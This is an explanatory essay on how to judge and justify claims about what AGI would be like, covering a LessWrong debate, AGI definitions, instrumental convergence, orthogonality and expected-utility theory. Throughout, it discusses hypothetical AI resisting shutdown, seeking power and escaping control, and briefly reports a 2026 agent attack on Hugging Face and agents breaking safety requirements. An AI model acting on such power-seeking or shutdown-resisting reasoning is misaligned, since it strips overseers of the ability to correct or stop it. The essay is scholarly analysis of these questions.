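# Claims about what AGI must be like: how to judge them and how to justify them to a non-specialist

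## The properties attributed to AGI, and the question a non-specialist asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers and philosophers have long argued about what such a system would be like. Some say that it would consistently pursue goals of its own, that it would gather power and resist shutdown, and that its goals would probably not be the ones its makers intended. Others are just as confident that an AGI would be a tool with no goals of its own, or that anything so intelligent would also be moral. These claims concern machines more capable than any researchers have studied, and most people who hear them have no training in the field, so a non-specialist will naturally ask why anyone should believe them.

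In 2022 a newcomer to LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of argument about AI risk, asked that question in a post titled *Convince me that humanity is as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky*. The newcomer, who signed himself Yitz, had noticed over a few months that many of the forum's users despaired of humanity's chances, most prominently its founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he could not see what justified the despair. His post lists nine assumptions that he took the pessimists to be making. In his account, they believed that AGI is possible and will arrive within a century or so, perhaps within a few years. They thought it would almost certainly have the wrong goals unless its builders knew how to give it the right ones and took care to do so. It would then do something horrible to people, if only as a side effect, its values would not come to resemble ours, and nobody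 would be able to stop it. They also believed that nobody yet knows how to give an AGI the right goals, and that a late solution would not help because the first badly built AGI would shut out any better one. They accepted that most AI researchers do not find this case compelling, and concluded that without drastic action the world as we know it will end soon.

Yitz thought most of the nine properties were heavily debated and none had been proved. He contrasted them with a major question about the foundations of mathematics, which Kurt Gödel settled with a proof that other mathematicians could check, after which the field moved on. Yitz knew of no similarly strong argument for any of the nine. He reasoned that if good arguments existed, most intelligent researchers would already have accepted them.

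Eleven answers followed. The most detailed went through the list item by item, and Yitz replied that he was now more or less convinced that AGI was possible, that it could well come within the century, that people would struggle to stop an AGI with the wrong goals, and that the first one to arrive would have a large advantage. He was still not convinced that an AGI would have the wrong goals by default, or that its values would be unlike ours.

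Another participant in the thread questioned the term "utility maximiser". Pessimists often describe an AGI as a utility maximiser, or expected-utility maximiser, meaning an agent that gives outcomes numerical scores and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. The participant asked what this description helps anyone predict, since an observer can fit such a scoring rule to any sequence of actions afterwards. Other newcomers have asked more bluntly why any AGI should fit the description when people, who are among the most intelligent things known, do not seem to fit it very well, and neither do governments.

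Yitz also wanted to hear the opposite case, which was the subject of a companion thread, *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI*. One reply there argued that it was premature to put the chance of destruction at 99 per cent or more, because nobody knows how transformative AI will work, how soon it will come or what future researchers will do to control it. By the same reasoning, 99 per cent confidence that AGI will be safe would also be premature.

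### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI mostly describe abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent; both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI more loosely as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly because it holds that human cognition is not itself general, and favours definitions based on how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

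None of these definitions includes goals of the system's own. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning, but planning means working out the steps to a goal, whether the goal is the system's own or given to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definition, finds that the well-educated-adult definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not state whether performing tasks on request is enough. Anyone who says that an AGI would have its own goals is therefore adding to the definition and needs to give a reason. The definitions don't rule out such goals, either. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, was also an early source of the claim, discussed below, that AI systems would seek to survive.

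A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Many of the most serious warnings are about superintelligence, though the people giving them often say "AGI".

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of what it expects them to bring about. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes artificial agents as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. An agent in this sense doesn't need feelings or consciousness. Its final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help with something else. If someone buys a train ticket to visit a friend, the visit is a final goal, or close to one, and the ticket is an instrumental goal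 that they would no longer have a reason to pursue if the friend cancelled.

A system is misaligned when it has goals that its makers or users did not intend. For example, a company might want an agent that leaves customers satisfied but get one that pursues high satisfaction ratings by any means that works. Misalignment doesn't require malice. Tarsney roughly defines the alignment problem as the problem of making sure that artificial agents want what we want them to want.

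Most systems now sold as AI agents are built around a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They start with a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units, and expose it to billions or trillions of examples, many of them text. The network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units when the prediction is wrong. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The rewards may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

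At this point the product answers prompts. To make it act, developers add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model a memory and tools such as a web browser, and lets it plan, take a step, look at the outcome and plan again. A user types an objective in ordinary language and the system works towards it. Tarsney judges that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that the larger systems built around them can behave as agents. The model's behaviour comes from training, not from a list of instructions written by programmers, and its inner workings remain poorly understood. This is one reason people can disagree so widely about what goals, if any, a more capable successor would have.

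### The properties in dispute

Four properties come up again and again, and each has its own advocates.

- Having goals. Many of the researchers who warn of catastrophe have agents in mind; Tarsney himself calls it a matter of debate whether every sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but thinks it likely that people will choose to build increasingly agentic ones.
- Choosing consistently. Yudkowsky has argued that anyone can represent a sufficiently optimised agent as an expected-utility maximiser, because agents of any other kind are open to sure losses, and optimisation would weed those out.
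- Seeking power and resisting shutdown. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental ones such as survival and resources, the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the point with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put power itself at the centre of the worry.
- Having unintended goals. Bostrom and Carlsmith are among those who expect serious difficulty in aligning agents of human-level ability or above, and Yudkowsky told Yitz that even cautious developers have no known plan for doing it.

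Each of these properties needs its own support, because a system could have one without another. People have goals but often choose inconsistently, and a system could in principle be misaligned in some trivial respect without seeking power. Specialists also disagree about the individual properties. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad, for example, think the existing arguments that AGI would seek power are inadequate.

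The opposite claims also attribute properties to AGI. One is that an AGI would be a tool. People who take this view say that a computer executes its software and has no initiative, so a more capable computer is only a more capable instrument in somebody's hands. The other is that intelligence brings morality with it, because a mind that understood the world well enough would also understand what is right and act on it. Yitz held a more cautious version of this second view. He expected different minds to drift towards some of the same basic values, much as unrelated crustaceans have repeatedly evolved the body of a crab. The person who wrote the detailed answer replied that the comparison suits instrumental goals, which can serve their purpose well or badly, but fails for final goals, which are the standard by which an agent judges everything else. Much of the disagreement about moral machines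 depends on whether that reply is right.

### A reason to check and a person to trust

Adam Zerner, who also answered Yitz's post, thought it conflated two requests, one to understand why something is true and the other to have good reason to believe it. He is very confident in the Big Bang, though he could not explain how it works, because people who seem to understand it also seem reliable to him and are judged reliable by many others. Zerner put his beliefs about AI in the same category. Despite a long time on the forum, he had little detailed grasp of the subject, but people he respected seemed to have one and were highly confident. A friend from outside the forum, whom he consulted to guard against groupthink, had also found the grim talk credible. Zerner concluded that Yitz should probably adopt these people's beliefs if he trusted them too.

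Yitz accepted the distinction but not the advice. He greatly trusted Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist, for his pioneering work in several subjects, but still doubted Penrose's argument that consciousness is not algorithmic. There were authorities outside the forum as well as inside it, and any of them could be wrong. He did admit that he had been confused in judging the arguments weak because most AI researchers had doubts, instead of looking at the reasons given.

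A non-specialist who asks for justification may therefore receive either a reason he can check or a person to trust. He can check a reason by examining its premises and following the steps to the conclusion. Before trusting a person, he has to consider matters such as what the person knows, how earlier predictions turned out, and whether equally qualified people agree. Both are legitimate, and as Zerner pointed out, hardly anyone could get through life on checked reasons alone. But they fail in different ways, and the listener can do different things with them afterwards. One participant observed that somebody who does not understand why alignment matters cannot explain it to anyone else, and that "I trust the people who say so" will not persuade a stranger.

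In conversation, a speaker usually gives a few steps of an argument and asks the listener to take the rest on trust, often without saying where the argument stops.

### Why the question has practical weight in late 2026

When Yitz wrote, ChatGPT did not yet exist. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of people using general-purpose AI in their daily lives at almost a billion. Agents have also become much more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Udinmwen (2026) reported these internal measurements on 21 November in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The results vary a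 great deal with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI adds that humans remain central to the research. On 20 November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

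The same generation of agents does less well on everyday personal tasks than these figures might suggest. ShellBench, a new test, gives them multi-step tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. The most advanced agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch story. They broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7 per cent of all attempts, and in one task they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3 per cent of the time.

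Companies already give agents parts of the work of building AI, and developers are testing agents on people's correspondence and bills. Safety researchers worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. Incidents since then include the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The risk also depends on whether a more capable system would ever try to escape control, which depends on the disputed properties. Governments and companies are now making decisions that assume some answer about those properties.

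Anyone judging such a claim, whether of danger or of safety, should start with its exact wording, since "an AGI could seek power" needs far less support than "any AGI must". The next step is to examine the theoretical arguments one property at a time: whether capable systems must choose consistently, whether agents with different goals would all want power, and whether training would produce goals that nobody intended. They should then look at how present systems behave in tests and in incidents. Some of the arguments and evidence will be beyond what a layperson can check, so they will have to decide which experts to believe and how far. They can then decide how confident to be in the claim and which side still needs to support its position. Explaining the result to someone outside the field comes last, because the explainer first needs to know how much of it rests on reasons and how much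 on trust in experts.

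## Stating the claim exactly: must, probably will, or could

Someone who says "AGI will resist being switched off" may mean that every possible AGI would resist, that the ones companies are likely to build probably would, or only that some AGI might. Listeners can't tell whether the evidence is enough until they know which one the speaker means.

The strength of a claim is whether it says that AGI must, probably will, or could have a property. Its scope is the set of systems it covers, which may be every possible AGI, most possible ones, or those that people are likely to build. In the sentence about switching off, "will" leaves the strength unclear and "AGI" leaves the scope unclear. People also tend to leave out a claim's conditions. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) reports Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", by which he meant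 tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. A system whose designers had removed such a tendency would therefore not be evidence against his claim.

The table separates six claims that people make with the same sentence.

| What the speaker may mean | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible AGI must resist shutdown. | A proof that starts from the definition of AGI and assumes nothing else | One consistent description of an AGI that lets people switch it off |
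| Most possible AGIs would resist. | An argument that covers most of the goals an AGI could have, with a defensible way of counting goals | A demonstration that the result changes when someone counts the goals differently |
| The AGIs that companies are likely to build will probably resist. | Evidence that present training methods produce resistance and that it persists as systems become more capable | Evidence that ordinary training removes it, even in very capable systems that cannot tell a test from real use |
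| At least one AGI will resist at some point. | A low rate of resistance across a large number of systems | Very little, short of reliable safeguards at every developer |
| An AGI could resist. | One consistent description, or a clear case in a less capable system | A proof that the idea contradicts itself or the laws of physics |
| An AGI that resisted would succeed. | Evidence that its abilities exceed those of the people and security measures around it | Evidence that people could still cut the power and find any copies |

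The claim that every possible AGI must resist shutdown is almost certainly false. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and it is easy to describe an AGI whose only goal is to finish a short job and then shut itself down. It is almost as easy to show that an AGI could resist. Most of the serious disagreement is about the systems that companies are likely to build, and neither a proof of possibility nor a single counterexample can settle that.

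A result about most possible AGIs predicts what the AGIs we are likely to get will be like only if there is also reason to think that developers' choices and methods will not steer them towards the exceptions. People often leave out that second step. Most possible arrangements of a pile of bricks are not houses, but builders still end up with houses because they do not lay bricks at random.

Claims that AGI will be safe also need to be stated exactly. "AGI will be a harmless tool" may mean that any AGI must be harmless, that companies will probably build harmless ones, or that somebody could build one. The third claim may well be true, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about what companies will build.

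Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AGI, makes a narrower claim than many listeners assume. He is close to certain that developers will fail if they use existing techniques, have limited time, and must succeed on the first attempt that is dangerous enough to kill everyone if it fails. He prefaced his 2022 list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone by saying that he wasn't calling anything about the problem impossible in principle. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would also settle for a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument is therefore not a claim that safe AGI is impossible, and saying that it is possible doesn't contradict him. A relevant objection would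 be that the techniques are better than he thinks, that there is more time, or that developers will get more than one try.

### Properties that enter through the definition

A claim can also include a property that no one has argued for, because the speaker's definition of "AGI" already contains it. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by scoring ten mental abilities, so a system that had all ten would be an AGI even if it only answered questions. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles quoted in *AGI Hype*, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The question-answering system would not meet this definition, however able it was, because it is not highly autonomous.

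Suppose that "highly autonomous" includes choosing actions for their expected results, so that only an agent can qualify. "AGI is an agent" is then true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried". But we can't work out from the Charter's definition whether a company will build a highly autonomous system. To judge that, we would have to look at what companies are developing and what their customers will pay for.

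Definitions of intelligence can bring in goals even earlier. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from more than 70 others: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It also quotes Russell, who calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants. Read strictly, these definitions imply that a thing with no goals has no intelligence, and so every artificial general intelligence has goals. But that conclusion follows from how Legg, Hutter and Russell chose to define a word, not from a discovery about future machines.

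The mistake does most harm when one argument combines two definitions of AGI. A forecaster who defines AGI by its abilities may say that it will arrive within ten years. A philosopher who uses the word only for agents may say that an AGI would have goals of its own. A listener who has heard both concludes that a machine with goals of its own will arrive within ten years. That conclusion could be wrong even if both speakers are right, because the first system with those abilities might not be an agent.

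Reassuring claims can rest on a definition too. One is that an AGI must be a tool because a computer, by definition, only carries out instructions. We can't predict from this definition what a language model with tools, a memory and a broad objective would do over a week of unsupervised work. Similarly, if someone calls a machine "truly intelligent" only when it is also wise and kind, then all truly intelligent machines are kind by definition. Withholding that label from a cruel machine that is brilliant at everything else would not make it less dangerous.

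Some critics think the term "AGI" is beyond repair. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that its definitions range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. *AGI Hype* cites a press report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI by the profit it makes, a measure unrelated to goals and not directly related to ability. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* calls AGI an ill-defined concept that serves as a thought exercise. It also cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77 per cent of experts said they would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. But that result is about research priorities, and experts could have the same priorities even if they thought the concept was clear.

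Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, goes further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article whose subtitle calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024) summarises an earlier version of his case. The fallacies he alleges include anthropomorphism (attributing human-like goals, desires and a motive of self-preservation to machines) and the assumption that superior calculation would give an AGI unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. Mueller thinks these ideas draw money and attention away from the risks of specific AI applications and encourage overregulation.

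Two of the objections are that a very capable machine would not try to preserve itself, and that it could not get its way if it did. These are claims about what such machines would be like, so they make sense only if the description of the machine means something. A critic who thinks "AGI" is an empty word therefore cannot also use it to assert that an AGI would have no motive to survive. If the word is the obstacle, both sides can instead describe the system they mean, including what it can do, how long it runs without supervision and what it has access to, though much of the original dispute will remain.

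### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

A claim about AGI can also be vague about how far the system would go. The claim that an AGI would resist being switched off, for example, could mean that it would argue politely or that it would secretly copy itself to computers around the world. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how important this distinction is for instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's proposal about shared instrumental goals.

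Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third, which he thinks any prediction of catastrophe needs.

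He calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization. It is easy to agree that money, for example, would help with many different goals, such as travelling, raising children or paying for medical research. This can be true even if no agent acts on it.

Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these useful things. It is harder to establish because an agent usually has several goals, and what serves one may damage another. Thorstad, for example, says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He may sometimes compromise on these values, but he will not abandon them for a large gain.

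The last claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, adds that many agents would be likely to pursue the useful things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power over its own future. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer rob banks to get it. Hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing as well as unachievable.

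The same three steps apply to shutdown. Staying switched on is useful to Russell's coffee-fetching robot. Whether it would act to stay on depends on its other goals, such as obeying its owner. Whether it would injure its owner to keep running is a further question. Thorstad points out that several recent authors define instrumental convergence purely as a claim about usefulness. Adam Bales and colleagues, for instance, define it as the claim that subgoals such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Anyone who starts from that definition and concludes that a machine would fight its operators has taken two more steps and needs an argument for each.

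Bostrom's wording is more careful than many summaries of it. He writes that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents that do not value survival for its own sake would still care about it "to some degree". He also allows that acquiring more resources may often not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks cheap technology or has equally powerful rivals.

The bank example shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, but not that an AGI would have scruples like Thorstad's. He leaves the bank alone because of his other values, and it is disputed whether training would give an AGI anything similar. He may also be demanding a broader claim than the warning requires. In the version of the argument that Thorstad reproduces, Carlsmith claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and a single successful one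 might be enough. But anyone who relies on this weaker claim still has to explain why such systems would not be so rare that nobody ever builds one. Thorstad concludes that neither the leading informal argument nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish the catastrophic claim.

A claim that AGI will be "misaligned" also needs to state how misaligned. Thorstad notes that a system would count as misaligned if it slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea. Anyone arguing that misalignment would lead to disaster has to show a much more severe form of it, such as a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of people losing control.

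### A claim of possibility that people hear as a prediction

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in the same 2012 paper, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

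He first warns against generalising from people. Two humans with very different personalities are still similar compared with the range of possible minds, because they have nearly identical brains and the same evolutionary history. A machine has no such history, so it need not care about food, reputation or its offspring. He then argues that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal, whether curing diseases or counting the grains of sand on a beach.

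If David Hume was right that belief alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire, a machine could know that counting sand was a waste of its time and carry on. Bostrom draws on Hume to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to believe this and stop. He adds that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, because the machine might have other desires strong enough to override the belief, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs that motivate action.

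Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and observes only that the man could still be superb at planning, which is all that intelligence means in the thesis.

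Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, starting with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Present-day systems also offer a little support. In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function, a rule that scores a system's behaviour, and the system learns to get high scores. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that developers can train a system to excel under almost any such rule, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game. Dung cautions that nobody knows whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks under just any reward function, and that it is less clear what would count as the final goal of a system trained another way.

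None of this shows how likely a real AGI is to have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses supporters of the orthogonality thesis of switching between three claims. The first is that an intelligent machine with almost any goal is possible. The second is that there is a substantial chance AI will be unfriendly. The third and strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost entirely unrelated, so AI is nearly certain to be incompatible with human survival. The arguments in Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers support the first claim, but the post holds that their language invites the stronger readings.

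The name may contribute to the misreading, since people who work with statistics often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The post's author asked forum users what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Some may have meant only that one does not logically imply the other. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose an answer about theoretical possibility. These polls are too small to show how common the stronger reading is, and the author guesses that anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of users who know the thesis read it that way.

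People usually argue from possibility to near-certainty by pointing to the number of possible goals. They say that only a tiny fraction of these goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence is very unlikely to have one of them. This treats developers as if they picked a goal at random. The post quotes Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asking why anyone should expect to hit such a small target without a specific reason. One obvious candidate is that almost all developers are aiming at it. Another is that some part of intelligence may bring certain motives with it. For example, perhaps a machine cannot model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Either suggestion may turn out to be wrong, but the thesis does not show that.

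Bostrom does make a claim about likelihood in the same paper. He says a superintelligence that values only calculating the digits of pi is probably technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. This engineering prediction predates today's language models and needs evidence of its own. He concludes from orthogonality only that we cannot blithely assume a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence and humility. That is a good answer to someone who is certain that AGI will be kind, but it doesn't support certainty that AGI will be hostile.

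### Whether a superintelligence would find moral truth and follow it

Some people reject even the "could" claim, at least for sufficiently intelligent minds. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a widespread unspoken assumption that better-performing machines will also be more moral. Before arguing against this assumption, Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, explains its appeal, which is that a more intelligent person should, other things being equal, be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg.

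The philosopher Peter Railton has a more developed version. He suggests, partly from research on psychopaths, that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a machine that became superintelligent would tend to become morally sensitive too. As Dung notes, this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since an immoral superintelligence would still be possible. But it would be unlikely, which would remove much of the practical worry.

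Dung replies that Railton's argument concerns moral understanding, while the thesis concerns final goals. A superintelligence might give better answers than anyone about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about the answers. If it ultimately wants only paperclips, its moral knowledge gives it no motive to want anything else.

Müller and Cannon think that this picture depends on an ambiguity. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. In the premise about control, they say, it means general intelligence, which is abilities like ours in every field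 but greater. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that something else has set.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. People can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons, so a mind that surpassed people at everything should be able to do this too, which makes the premise about goals doubtful. If intelligence is purely instrumental, the premise about control becomes doubtful instead. A Go program can be unbeatable and still be no danger to anyone, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win once someone has turned it off, or that it could improve its chances by killing all humans. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think those things could not also think that some things are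 more important than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the Go machine could consider whether other things are better than winning at Go. His paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) distinguishes considering a statement from believing it. An intelligent mind can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that it is. The Go machine's only standard for "better" is "better for winning at Go", and by that standard it is false that other things are better. The machine would understand the suggestion and reject it. Häggström therefore thinks that one notion of intelligence is enough for both premises, since every kind of reasoning, including reasoning about ethics, can serve whatever goal the machine has.

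He argues that such a machine would rarely change its final goal because it would judge any new goal by its current one. Suppose its goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and it considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its current goal would nearly always lead to more. One exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in reach unless it adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. It would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

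Yitz received the same reply on LessWrong. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its real final goal. He concedes that this is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what he is defending. He also leaves open whether people have final goals at all. His mechanism works for an agent with one fixed goal that governs all its choices, so its relevance to AGI depends on whether an AGI would be that sort of agent.

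Moral philosophy offers another way to reject orthogonality. Häggström says this would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited by Dung, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements bring motivation with them, and 45 per cent favoured rejecting it. Dung adds that realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism, so the combination of the two views is probably less popular than the separate figures suggest. Many internalists hold a weaker version, in which the motivation can fail or appears only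 in people who are, for example, psychologically normal.

Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect anyone from a superintelligence. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but feel no pull to act on it. Strong internalists do not deny that such people exist, but they say that an amoralist who announces that killing is wrong is not making a genuine moral judgement, because the motivation is missing. They could say the same about a superintelligence that agreed killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is a theory about what counts as a moral judgement, so it does not predict that intelligence will produce the motivation to act morally.

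An AGI could also be moral without being safe for people. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true morality turns out to be that pleasure should be maximized. A superintelligence that followed it faithfully would have strong reasons to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best. Someone who expects AGI to be harmless because it will be moral is also assuming that morality rules out harming people.

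Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there may be a middle case between all minds arriving at the same moral goals and minds being able to keep any goals at all. Minds that reflect on their goals might settle on one of a limited number of final sets of goals, depending on the goals they started with. Developers would then have less choice over a superintelligence's lasting goals than the orthogonality thesis implies, but the starting goals they gave it would still matter.

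Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true but does not think anyone can rule it out. He therefore gives it some probability between zero and one, which lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. From the two premises alone, he concludes only that the risk is above zero. He also gives his own estimate of about 10 per cent over the next hundred years, but refers readers to a whole book for the arguments behind it.

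## Whether a capable system must have consistent goals

Häggström's paperclip machine has one final goal and judges every choice by it. Many people who warn about AGI think any sufficiently capable system would end up choosing in roughly this way, whatever its goal. Their main argument is Yudkowsky's point about sure losses, which rests on expected-utility theory, the mathematics economists use to describe consistent choice.

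### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays £8 on heads and costs £2 on tails. Weighting each result by its probability gives the bet's expected value, (0.5 × £8) − (0.5 × £2) = £3. People care about more than money, so expected-utility theory replaces the pounds with utilities, numbers that represent how much an agent wants each outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

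An agent counts as a maximiser if it chooses as if it were doing the calculation, whether or not it does. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which agents choose this way. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit the formula if and only if they meet four conditions, or axioms, which *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) lists as follows.

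- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence. If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y when the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing either way. The same holds for any other percentage.
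- Continuity. If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when the odds of X are good enough, and loses to Y when they are bad enough.

The utilities come from an agent's preferences over gambles. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a day off and a day off to a day at work. We can give the holiday a utility of 1 and the day at work a utility of 0. To find the utility of the day off, we offer the agent a choice between the day off for certain and a gamble that yields the holiday with probability p and work otherwise. The agent takes the gamble when p is high, takes the day off when p is low, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.6, the day off has a utility of 0.6. Independence then lets us replace the day off with the gamble in any larger lottery, so an even chance of a day off or work has a utility of 0.3, the same as a 30 per cent chance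 of the holiday.

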